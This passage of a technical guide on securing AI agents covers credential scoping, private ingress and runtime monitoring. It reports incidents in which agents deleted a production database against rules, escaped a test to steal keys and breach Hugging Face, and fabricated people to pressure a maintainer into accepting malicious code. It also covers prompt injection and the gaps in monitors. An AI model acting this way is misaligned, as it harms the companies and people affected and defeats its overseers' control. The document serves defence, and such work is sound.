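- The service answers with a secret token, which the program must include in every later request. The token lasts up to six hours and works only on that machine.
- The service refuses to issue a token if the request carries a header showing that a proxy forwarded it.
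- By default, the network packets that carry the token expire after one hop, so a machine that someone has misconfigured as a router cannot pass the token on.

AWS reported that requiring both a PUT request and a session token stopped the vast majority of the real forgery flaws it had analyzed. But it left both versions on by default and described the old one as fully secure. Four years later, InfoQ (2023) reported that new machine types would support only the second version by default, although customers could still turn on the first.

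IMDSv2 protects against an attacker who can only make a program send a limited kind of request. An attacker who controls an agent can usually run commands, and following the new protocol takes just two short ones in AWS's demonstration. So the support company also needs to block access to the metadata address from inside the sandbox. If the agent needs the machine's role, that role should have only the agent's permissions, because any process that can reach the metadata service can get the role's keys.

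### Passing on fewer rights

A program often has to give another program part of its authority. The support company's scheduler, for example, may have a credential that covers every customer's records, while each job needs only one customer's. Within AWS, a session policy can narrow the credential for each job, but AWS caps the policy's text at 2,048 characters, according to its *AssumeRole* documentation, which limits how detailed a policy for a single task can be.

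Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google described in 2014, allow a holder to narrow a token without contacting the service that issued it. The service starts with a secret key k and an identifier, and computes a signature with HMAC, a function that produces a short code only someone with the key can compute:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

To add a restriction c₁, such as "only customer 4127", the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

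s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way. Removing c₁ would require s₀, which the recipient can't compute from s₁. When the service receives the token, it recomputes the chain from k and checks that the request satisfies every restriction. The scheduler has to add its restrictions before the token enters the sandbox, because an attacker who obtained the unrestricted token could use it instead.

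In OAuth token exchange, a 2020 internet standard, an authorization server issues the narrower credential. The scheduler presents its own token and requests a new one with a particular audience and scope. This suits companies that want a central record of who delegated what. The standard lets the server's policy determine what to grant, so a new token could carry broader rights than the original unless the company configures the server to prevent it.

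Neither method prevents someone from copying the narrower token and using it elsewhere. A key-bound token addresses this by requiring the caller to prove it has a particular private key. In DPoP, an OAuth extension from 2023, the program signs a short statement of each request's HTTP method, URL and time. The service checks that the signing key matches the one recorded in the token, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key.

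If the private key is in the agent's memory, an attacker who controls the process can copy both the credential and the key. Keeping the key in separate hardware or in a process outside the sandbox prevents the attacker from copying it, but they can still request signatures for as long as they control the agent.

### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the secret and adds it to the agent's requests. To read a ticket, the support agent sends a request without a key or with a placeholder. The broker identifies which sandbox sent the request, checks that the agent may use this service, adds the real key and forwards the request. The decrypting proxy from the company's egress policy can do this because it already reads the full request.

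Anthropic notes that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leave it, whether through an attacker, a careless user or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain. The virtual machine gets a session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can cancel without canceling the user's own access. Code in the virtual machine can still read that token, so the design limits what a thief can steal but doesn't remove every secret.

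The broker must send each key only to the service it belongs to. If it added the ticket system's key to any request the agent labeled as a ticket request, the attacker could send such a request to another server and collect the key there. A permitted service can also leak a key by repeating the request's headers in its reply, as some debugging pages do.

An attacker who controls an agent can use its credentials through the broker without ever seeing them. Suppose the attacker controls the support agent and asks for the purchase history of every customer. The query comes from the right sandbox and goes to the right database, so the broker adds the password and the attacker gets the records. If the broker held an administrator's password and checked only the destination, the attacker could delete the customer table in the same way.

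When a broker outside the sandbox holds the key, an attacker can use it only while they control the agent, so the company can end their access by shutting down the sandbox, without replacing the key. The broker can also keep its own log, which the attacker can't edit from inside the sandbox. But the agent can still do anything the broker will do for it, so the company has to limit the key's permissions or have the broker check the content of each request. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds the secrets of every agent it serves.

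### The confused deputy

A broker that adds its password to an attacker's query has the problem that Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. It had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to write debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

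The compiler had its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output. When it opened a file, nothing in the request showed which permission it was using. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable references that combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. The user would have to pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file wouldn't have a capability for it.

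An agent under prompt injection is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, except that it takes instructions in ordinary language from many sources at once. In the Supabase demonstration, a stranger wrote the support ticket, but the database commands ran with the developer's permissions. A separate credential for each ticket would apply Hardy's idea, because instructions hidden in the ticket could not give the agent access to another customer's rows.

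This works because the scheduler knows which customer a job concerns before the agent starts. Nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose agent will need to access. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app's developers choose from a fixed set of permissions, and an analyst can inspect its code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect because it decides on its steps as it runs.

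In one GitLab example, an agent asked to summarize an issue finds that it depends on another issue and summarizes both. The user would probably want that. A credential limited to the first issue would prevent it, but a credential that let the agent follow any link on the page would also let an attacker who controls the page choose what the agent reads next.

The company could let the agent ask for more access when it needs it, but then somebody has to judge the request. If a model judges it after reading the same page, the attacker's text can influence the decision. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest clearing the agent's context and working out its permissions again whenever the user sets a new task. This is secure, but the agent forgets what it has learned. They consider the general problem of predicting a safe policy from a request unsolved.

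Another approach is to settle the plan before the agent reads anything hostile. In two research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, the agent first writes a program for the whole task, and ordinary security analysis can then check where data would flow. This depends on tools with clear meanings, which a browser agent that only clicks and types does not have. A third system, ceLLMate, therefore applies a security policy to the web requests that the clicks produce.

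For now, a coding assistant that might debug a web page and later repair a database tends to accumulate whatever credentials its user has.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account, written about 30 hours later. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command that completed the deletion in nine seconds.

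The agent had instructions against destructive actions from Cursor and from PocketOS's project rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the command and its result are not in dispute.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing in Railway's process warned that it could also delete production data. The article claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one is in effect an administrator's key. In Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says instead that the token had account scope, the widest of four levels, and that a suitable narrower one existed. The post also accepts that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice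 obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

Railway's documentation settles part of the disagreement. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only in one environment of one project, so Crane was wrong that customers could not restrict a token to staging. But the documentation lists no API token limited to particular operations, such as managing domains. A Railway customer, 0xsikipon, in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, also reports that project tokens can delete volumes. If the same was true in April, the available scopes would have had these effects:

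| Token in the file | Deleting the production volume |
|---|---|
| Account token, which the agent found | Succeeds |
| Workspace token for PocketOS's workspace | Succeeds |
| Project token for production | Succeeds |
| Project token for staging | Fails |
| Token for managing domains only | Fails, but Railway offered no such API token |

A project token limited to one environment would therefore have saved the database only if the domain work didn't need access to production. Crane created the token to manage domains for the company's services, which suggests that it did. A project token for production would have protected PocketOS's other projects but not this database. Only a limit on operations would have allowed the domain work in production while blocking the deletion. Crane is right that this control was missing, though the article overstates how little control customers had.

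Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes the token as long-lived. If it had expired after the domain work, the agent could not have used it. Railway's OAuth access tokens, by contrast, expire after an hour and cover only the projects the user chooses. Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would also have stopped this deletion, although the agent might have found another credential.

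Better token pages would help with the mistake that Railway acknowledges. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, added token presets such as read-only access, each with a summary of what the token can do (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Crane would have learned from a clear summary that the token could delete volumes, but Railway would still have had no domain-only permission.

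Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The agent called the API directly, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since recovered PocketOS's data and applied the same delay to the API. The delay protects customers from a mistaken deletion even if the token is too broad, but it doesn't stop someone from using that token to copy data.

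## Restricting who can connect to the agent

The support agent accepts only one kind of inbound connection, which the company's scheduler uses to start a job. Anyone else who can open that connection may be able to give the agent instructions, call its tools, or exploit a flaw in the server that listens for requests. The outside services would accept what the agent did next because it would still be using its own valid credentials.

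### What strangers can do with an exposed server

The security company Wiz looked for MCP servers that organizations had left open to the internet. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that some of them offer an agent with shell access as a single tool, so every request to the tool is a prompt to the agent. One such agent refused to show the researchers its AWS credentials but returned them when asked to validate its role by retrieving the machine's metadata.

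Other servers run whatever tool the caller asks for, using credentials stored on the server. One gave a named person's retirement balance to a caller who had not logged in. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The system behind the server receives an ordinary request with a valid credential, so no failed login triggers an alarm.

Logins don't help if the server itself has a flaw. The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers manage their hosting accounts through AI assistants. According to David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, an attacker exploited a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who had used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. A service accepts a session token in place of a new login, so the attacker didn't need passwords.

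### How many servers are exposed

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026, four days after it began looking for them. By May 6 it had counted more than 21,000. Much of that increase probably came from Censys finding services that were already online, but Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reported that the number of exposed servers had nearly tripled in recent months.

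Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* sorts the services by the tools they advertise. It found 687 offering control of the underlying system, such as running commands, and 1,056 offering database queries. Censys never called the tools and suspects that one of the most alarming servers was a decoy, so these figures measure exposure rather than proven access.

Wiz did call some tools, though none that could write or delete. It found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those exposed at least one server. About 70% of the exposed servers gave their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, 42% returned real data, and 10% exposed a sensitive system. Some servers allow anonymous access on purpose, so the 10% figure is the most worrying.

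MCP's first version had no authentication, and the March 2025 version made it optional. Wiz found nearly all exposed servers still using the first version, whereas Censys found 89% using the second. A server that supports the version a client requests normally replies with that version, so the results may differ only because the two scans requested different versions.

A server's owner can't rely on it staying hidden from strangers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a search of eleven kinds of source, including package registries, internet scan databases and public logs of new website certificates. The search confirmed 640 live servers in July 2026.

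### Four designs for private ingress

The main designs differ in what they check and where.

| Design | Who proves their identity | What checks it | If an attacker gets past the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public address | Nobody | Nothing; the internet has no route to the agent | Any machine with a route can connect |
| Private network | Each machine, when it joins | The service that manages membership | The attacker's machine becomes a member |
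| Identity-checking proxy | The caller, on every request | The proxy | The attacker can send the agent requests |
| Tunnel opened from inside | The program that opens the tunnel; callers only if the relay requires it | The relay at the other end | The attacker can reach the agent through the relay |

Removing the agent's public address is the simplest option, and it stops everyone who scans from outside the network. It doesn't stop a compromised machine on the same network. It also depends on the security of the cloud control plane, because anyone with the right permissions there can make the agent reachable from the internet again. In July 2026, agents that had broken out of an OpenAI test environment used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept internet traffic and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure.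 It has since added controls that prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers there.

A private network, often called a VPN, connects machines in different places as though they were in one office. The network's rules determine which other machines each one can reach. If those rules are too loose, someone who steals one laptop may be able to connect to the agent.

An identity-checking proxy suits callers who connect from anywhere, because the proxy can have a public address while the agent has a private one. The proxy protects the agent only if there is no other route to it. An attacker who takes over the proxy can collect the tokens that callers send to it, so an audience limit on those tokens matters here too.

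With a tunnel, a small program near the agent opens an outbound connection to a relay, and the relay sends requests back over it. The company doesn't have to open an inbound port, but a tunnel can make a private server public if the relay doesn't check callers. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found servers behind consumer tunnels among 15,465 listed in public MCP directories. Censys found one, apparently on someone's personal laptop, that offered a full command shell and clipboard access.

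An attacker who already controls the agent can also open a tunnel, which is how a remote shell gets around a firewall that blocks only inbound traffic. Keeping inbound access closed therefore requires limits on outbound connections. If the company uses a tunnel, its egress policy should allow that tunnel's relay and no other relay.

### Admitting only the scheduler

An identity-checking proxy suits the support agent. The company gives the agent a private address and sets the firewall to accept connections only from the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. To start a job, the scheduler gets a short-lived signed token from the cloud provider and sends it to the proxy with a ticket number. The proxy checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for this agent and issued to the scheduler. It also checks that the request contains only a ticket number.

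Suppose an attacker takes over the company's public website, which runs on the same private network as the agent. The agent would accept a connection from the website's machine if a private address were its only protection. In this setup, the firewall blocks direct connections from that machine to the agent, and the proxy rejects any caller without the scheduler's token.

An attacker who controls the scheduler passes every check, but can only ask the agent to work on a ticket, because the proxy rejects any other text. If the proxy crashes, jobs stop until someone restarts it, but for a support team that delay does much less harm than an agent that takes jobs from anyone.

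### Why local is not private

Developers often run an agent's tools on their own computer and have them listen at localhost, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Those programs include the web browser, which runs code from every site the developer visits. Doppler (2026), a company that sells software for managing secrets, describes how this exposed one developer tool (CVE-2025-49596). The tool offered a local MCP interface without properly checking which website a request came from, and researchers showed that a malicious page could send requests to it through the visitor's browser. A firewall at the edge of the network would not block these requests, because they start on the developer's own machine.

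Many local MCP servers exchange text directly with the program that started them instead of using a network port. They need no login because the operating system keeps other programs out of that channel. Doppler warns that teams sometimes move such a server onto the network, and then into production, without adding authentication.

Hostile input can also arrive without a network connection to the agent. This happened in three Claude Code flaws, where the tool processed a folder's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one, a developer who opened a downloaded project just to review a proposed change could set off the attacker's command.

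Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. A user who agrees without looking at the settings could presumably still run a hostile command. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening on localhost like requests from the internet, because being local doesn't make them safe.

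### The key to Hugging Face's private network

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a security test broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face connected its machines through a private network from Tailscale, and the models got into that network with a valid key.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at 20:23 UTC on July 11, an agent read a stored object that held 136 production keys. One was a reusable Tailscale key for adding machines that run automated software tests. An hour later the agent used it to add a Hugging Face machine it already controlled. Early the next morning it began adding sandboxes from outside the company, each with a random name and a new address, bringing the total to 181 enrollments.

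OpenAI identifies the outside environment as a public application hosted on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application required no login, and an agent had already exploited it to gain full control of its container. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) quotes the command that started the Tailscale software there, taken from Hugging Face's timeline. The command kept Tailscale's state in memory and didn't change the machine's own network setup. The stolen key was enough to add the container to Hugging Face's network.

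Each new member received the same access as a test machine. According to OpenAI, this let the agents get around the network protection on Hugging Face's code repositories and copy data they couldn't otherwise have reached.

Tailscale says that the agents exploited no flaw in its software, but that it should have been able to prevent the intrusion anyway. It says workload identity, flow logs and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. This account is partly advertising, because Tailscale sells the product it recommends.

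Tailscale's case for workload identity is persuasive. In the method it describes, a test machine requests a short-lived signed token from its cloud provider, and Tailscale checks the token before admitting the machine with the access assigned to that job. There would have been no reusable key for the agent to copy to Modal. With careful configuration, the token would be useless outside the test system. But an attacker who controls a real test machine could still join from there, and the agents were already inside Hugging Face before they used Tailscale.

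Short-lived tokens also depend on the security of the key that signs them. Hugging Face kept a signing key for its own identity tokens in its cluster, and the agent stole that too. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains that a thief with such a key can issue new tokens for any service that trusts the key. Having the cloud provider sign the tokens prevents this particular theft because the provider keeps the key.

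The case for flow logs, which record which machines connect to which, is weaker. The 181 new members with random names should have stood out, but only to someone who was looking. Safer defaults help customers who never change the settings, but they can be hard to ship. For example, Tailscale can tie a member's key to a security chip in its machine, but had to turn this off by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' hardware. Tying keys to chips wouldn't have stopped these enrollments anyway, because the agents were adding new machines, not copying an existing member's key.

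NetFoundry, a competitor that also has a product to sell, argues in *Hugging Face Breach* for one-time enrollment that requires the machine to prove what it is. Both companies agree that the basic failure was a reusable key that worked for whoever held it.

Private ingress therefore depends on credentials. The support agent's proxy relies on the scheduler's token, and the agent's private address stays private only while the company protects its cloud administrators' keys. An attacker who steals the right credential doesn't have to get around the network restriction. The company should keep these credentials out of the agent's sandbox and any store the agent can read.

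### Hostile text needs no connection

Even if private ingress works perfectly, the support agent still reads text from strangers. Anyone who can file a ticket can put instructions in it, and the scheduler will start a job that passes those instructions to the agent.

IBM researchers used the same route against a proprietary assistant that fixes bugs in GitHub projects. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can only open an issue, GitHub's form of ticket. The attacker hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the project's owner saw an ordinary bug report while the assistant read the raw text, which included the instructions. When the owner tagged the issue for the assistant, the assistant ran the attacker's commands on its own server.

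The commands opened a connection from that server to one the testers controlled. The testers used it to reach storage that held copies of other projects. The owner in this attack could not see what the assistant would read, although the assistant's developers had argued that an owner who tags an issue consents to everything the assistant then does.

Web pages, files and messages between colleagues can carry instructions in the same way. After the phishing exercise at Anthropic, staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

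## Monitoring the agent while it runs

Some runtime monitors block an agent's action, while others only raise an alarm. Similarly, the distinctive string in Anthropic's Slack thread could reveal that an agent had read the malicious prompt, but could not stop the agent from reading it. Monitoring matters most for harmful actions that the other controls have to allow, such as a compromised support agent reading every customer's records when its ticket concerns only one customer.

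### What a monitor can see

The company could watch the support agent at four points.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Requests that programs make to the kernel, such as opening a file or starting a process | The purpose of the request, and what a remote service did afterwards |
| Network flows | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged | The content of the data |
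| Cloud audit logs | Requests to the cloud provider's services, and the identity that made each one | Activity inside the sandbox, and services outside that cloud |
| Tool calls | The tool the model chose and the input it supplied | What a script does once the tool has started it |

Suppose a malicious ticket leads the agent to look up every customer's purchases and upload the result as a report. The system calls show a database connection and an upload, which happen on every job. The network flows show an unusually large transfer from the database, but a long legitimate report could look the same. The cloud audit log shows an authorized upload to the right folder. The tool calls are the most informative here because they include a query that names no customer.

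A compromised agent can falsify its own records, so the company should rely mainly on the database's query log and the proxy's log. It also has to make sure the right logs are turned on, because cloud services usually record changes to their settings by default, but many record reads of individual files only if the customer enables this.

### Blocking and alerting

A monitor that only raises alerts can work from a copy of the records, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It can also compare many sessions before raising an alert, but the harm may be done by then. A monitor that blocks actions has to check each one before it happens, which delays the agent, and a wrong decision can stop legitimate work.

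Claude Code's auto mode is a blocking monitor that replaces most permission requests with a second model's judgment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and searches go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can check later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. If it would block, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

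The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the tools' results, because hostile text usually arrives there. Without this context, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads them.

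Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally checked only a sample of transcripts from its model evaluations, after the runs had ended. It changed this after finding that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents during testing. A classifier now blocks attempts to escape an internal test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

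### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce. His monitor watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break the policy. The decision can depend only on the steps so far and the one about to happen, not on what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Firewalls and operating-system permission checks are monitors in this sense.

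A policy has to meet three conditions before such a monitor can enforce it:

1. Each run of the program complies or fails by itself, whatever other runs might look like.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is any run, then

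σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. In words, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which nothing could make it acceptable, and the monitor has to halt the program before that point.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. The support company could use the same design to stop a job that has read one customer's records from reading another's. Basin et al. (2012) confirm that rules like these, which decide access based on past events, fall within Schneider's class.

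A monitor can't enforce exactly the policy the company most wants, which is that reports reveal nothing about customers to people who shouldn't know it. A report reveals a customer's purchases if it would have been different had the purchases been different, and observing one run isn't enough to determine that. The monitor could instead forbid all uploads after the agent reads customer records, but then the agent couldn't write most of its reports. Schneider points out that monitors sold as preventing information leaks enforce some stricter rule like this one.

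A monitor can't check a promise that every job eventually finishes, though for a different reason. A stalled job might still finish, so the monitor can never declare a violation. If the promise sets a ten-minute deadline, the monitor can declare a violation as soon as a job misses it.

These limits apply even to a monitor that always recognizes the forbidden step. Auto mode's classifier has to judge whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted, so it also makes mistakes.

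### Why most alerts are false

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with auto mode's published error rates would catch about 83 of the harmful actions (83%) and wrongly flag about 4,000 of the harmless ones (0.4%).

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 4,000 | About 995,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 2% of the flagged actions are harmful, or one in 49. The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

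pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, r is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on p. If one action in 100 were harmful, about two-thirds of the flags would be real. At one in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008% before even half of them were.

Auto mode already removes most of the false alarms by checking each flagged action a second time. The quick first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, about 85,000 in this example, and catches about 93 of the 100 harmful ones. The second check clears about 81,000 of those false alarms but also lets through about ten more harmful actions.

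How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so 4,000 false alarms in a million actions are tolerable. If a person had to spend ten minutes on each flag, the reviews would take about 680 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless actions. People who see mostly false alarms may also start to assume that the next one is false. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

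### What the approval and catch rates measure

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests had risen from 93% to 97% by August 2026. Neither rate measures how well people spot danger, because most requests are probably harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

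The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so the later decline is good evidence of approval fatigue. People can also push back when a question deserves thought. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

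Auto mode's 83% catch rate comes from a much smaller sample of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than its user wanted, for example by using a credential it happened to find. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, so the true catch rate may be lower.

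In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, where consent was presumably less ambiguous.

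Results vary sharply with the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it shows that the 83% figure can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of work.

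A low attack success rate can also be due more to the model than to its monitor. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode had very few attacks left to stop.

### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

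An alert prevents harm only if detection and response together take less time than the damage does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded quickly to a problem it had detected late.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. The agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

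In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that several came close and that avoiding harm in those cases depended on people being vigilant.

The actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces.

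Responding faster to the alert would have made little difference, since almost all the delay came before it. AISI says its general security monitoring detected the traffic afterward, and that a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. The general monitor flagged an unusual route out of the network, but it had no information about the task, so it couldn't determine that attacking an open-source project was not allowed.

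AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by October the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and changed how it designs them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

Early detection doesn't help if nobody acts on it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected port scanning (probing machines for services to connect to) on June 27, but that the evaluation continued.

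Other damage happens too fast for a human to respond. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Only a control that blocks the command or makes it reversible can help in such cases. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives people time to act on an alert before the data is gone.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor can also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it. In the AISI incident, however, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. A monitor that accepted this description would have concluded that the target was permitted.

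*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the incident, in which the evidence Mythos 5 gave for its claim often proved nothing. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers commonly keep such files. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

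Anthropic similarly concluded that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look justified. Auto mode's classifier isn't given the reasoning, so this problem affects it less. But it could miss misbehavior that shows only in the model's reasoning, which is why Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitor complementary.

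### Isolation makes the agent harder to watch

Many companies run endpoint detection software on their employees' computers to look for suspicious programs and file changes. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. Cowork's code runs in a virtual machine, which isolates it from the host computer but also prevents the security software from inspecting it. From the host, the whole virtual machine looks like a single process.

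Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. It moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine partly because they were harder to audit there. Administrators can now treat these servers like other installed software, but the virtual machine no longer isolates them.

Installing the security software inside the virtual machine would restore its view of individual programs and files, but an attacker who gained full control of the machine could tamper with the software or its reports. A monitor outside the machine is safer from the attacker but can observe only what crosses the boundary, such as network requests and changes to shared files.

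For the support agent, the company could use records from both inside and outside the sandbox. Those from inside would help it reconstruct an ordinary failure in detail. It should base its alarms on the proxy, the database and the storage service, and should not treat a lack of warnings from inside the sandbox as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Should monitoring be the main control?

Some security companies argue for monitoring an agent's behavior while it runs. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point*, Shreyans Mehta, the technology chief of Cequence Security, argues that a credential shows who an agent represents but not whether it is still doing its job. A token that lasts a few minutes covers thousands of actions by a fast agent. Mehta describes agents that made thousands of legitimate calls before they began looking for files they had no permission to access.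 Their credentials were valid and they had received no hostile input, so the change was detectable only by monitoring their behavior.

The point about credentials is right, but the example is weaker than it looks because properly enforced permissions would have blocked access to those files whether or not anyone was watching. Mehta also counts sandboxes and outbound limits among the runtime controls, so part of the argument supports hard limits. *When AI agents attack* (Stevens, 2026) uses the AISI incident to argue for software that detects unusual behavior, which Stevens's employer, Darktrace, sells. A traffic anomaly did expose the incident, but only after agents had spent three days acting against real people.

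Hard limits are needed because the monitor misses some harmful actions. In the example above, it misses 17, and any one of them could delete a customer table. A database role without delete permission would block any such deletion. AISI (2026) concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

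Hard limits also make monitoring more accurate. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, so users had far fewer decisions to make and less reason to tire of them. On the support agent's network, the firewall or proxy blocks connections to any destination outside the permitted five. Attempts to make such connections are rare in normal work, so an alert about one deserves a person's attention.

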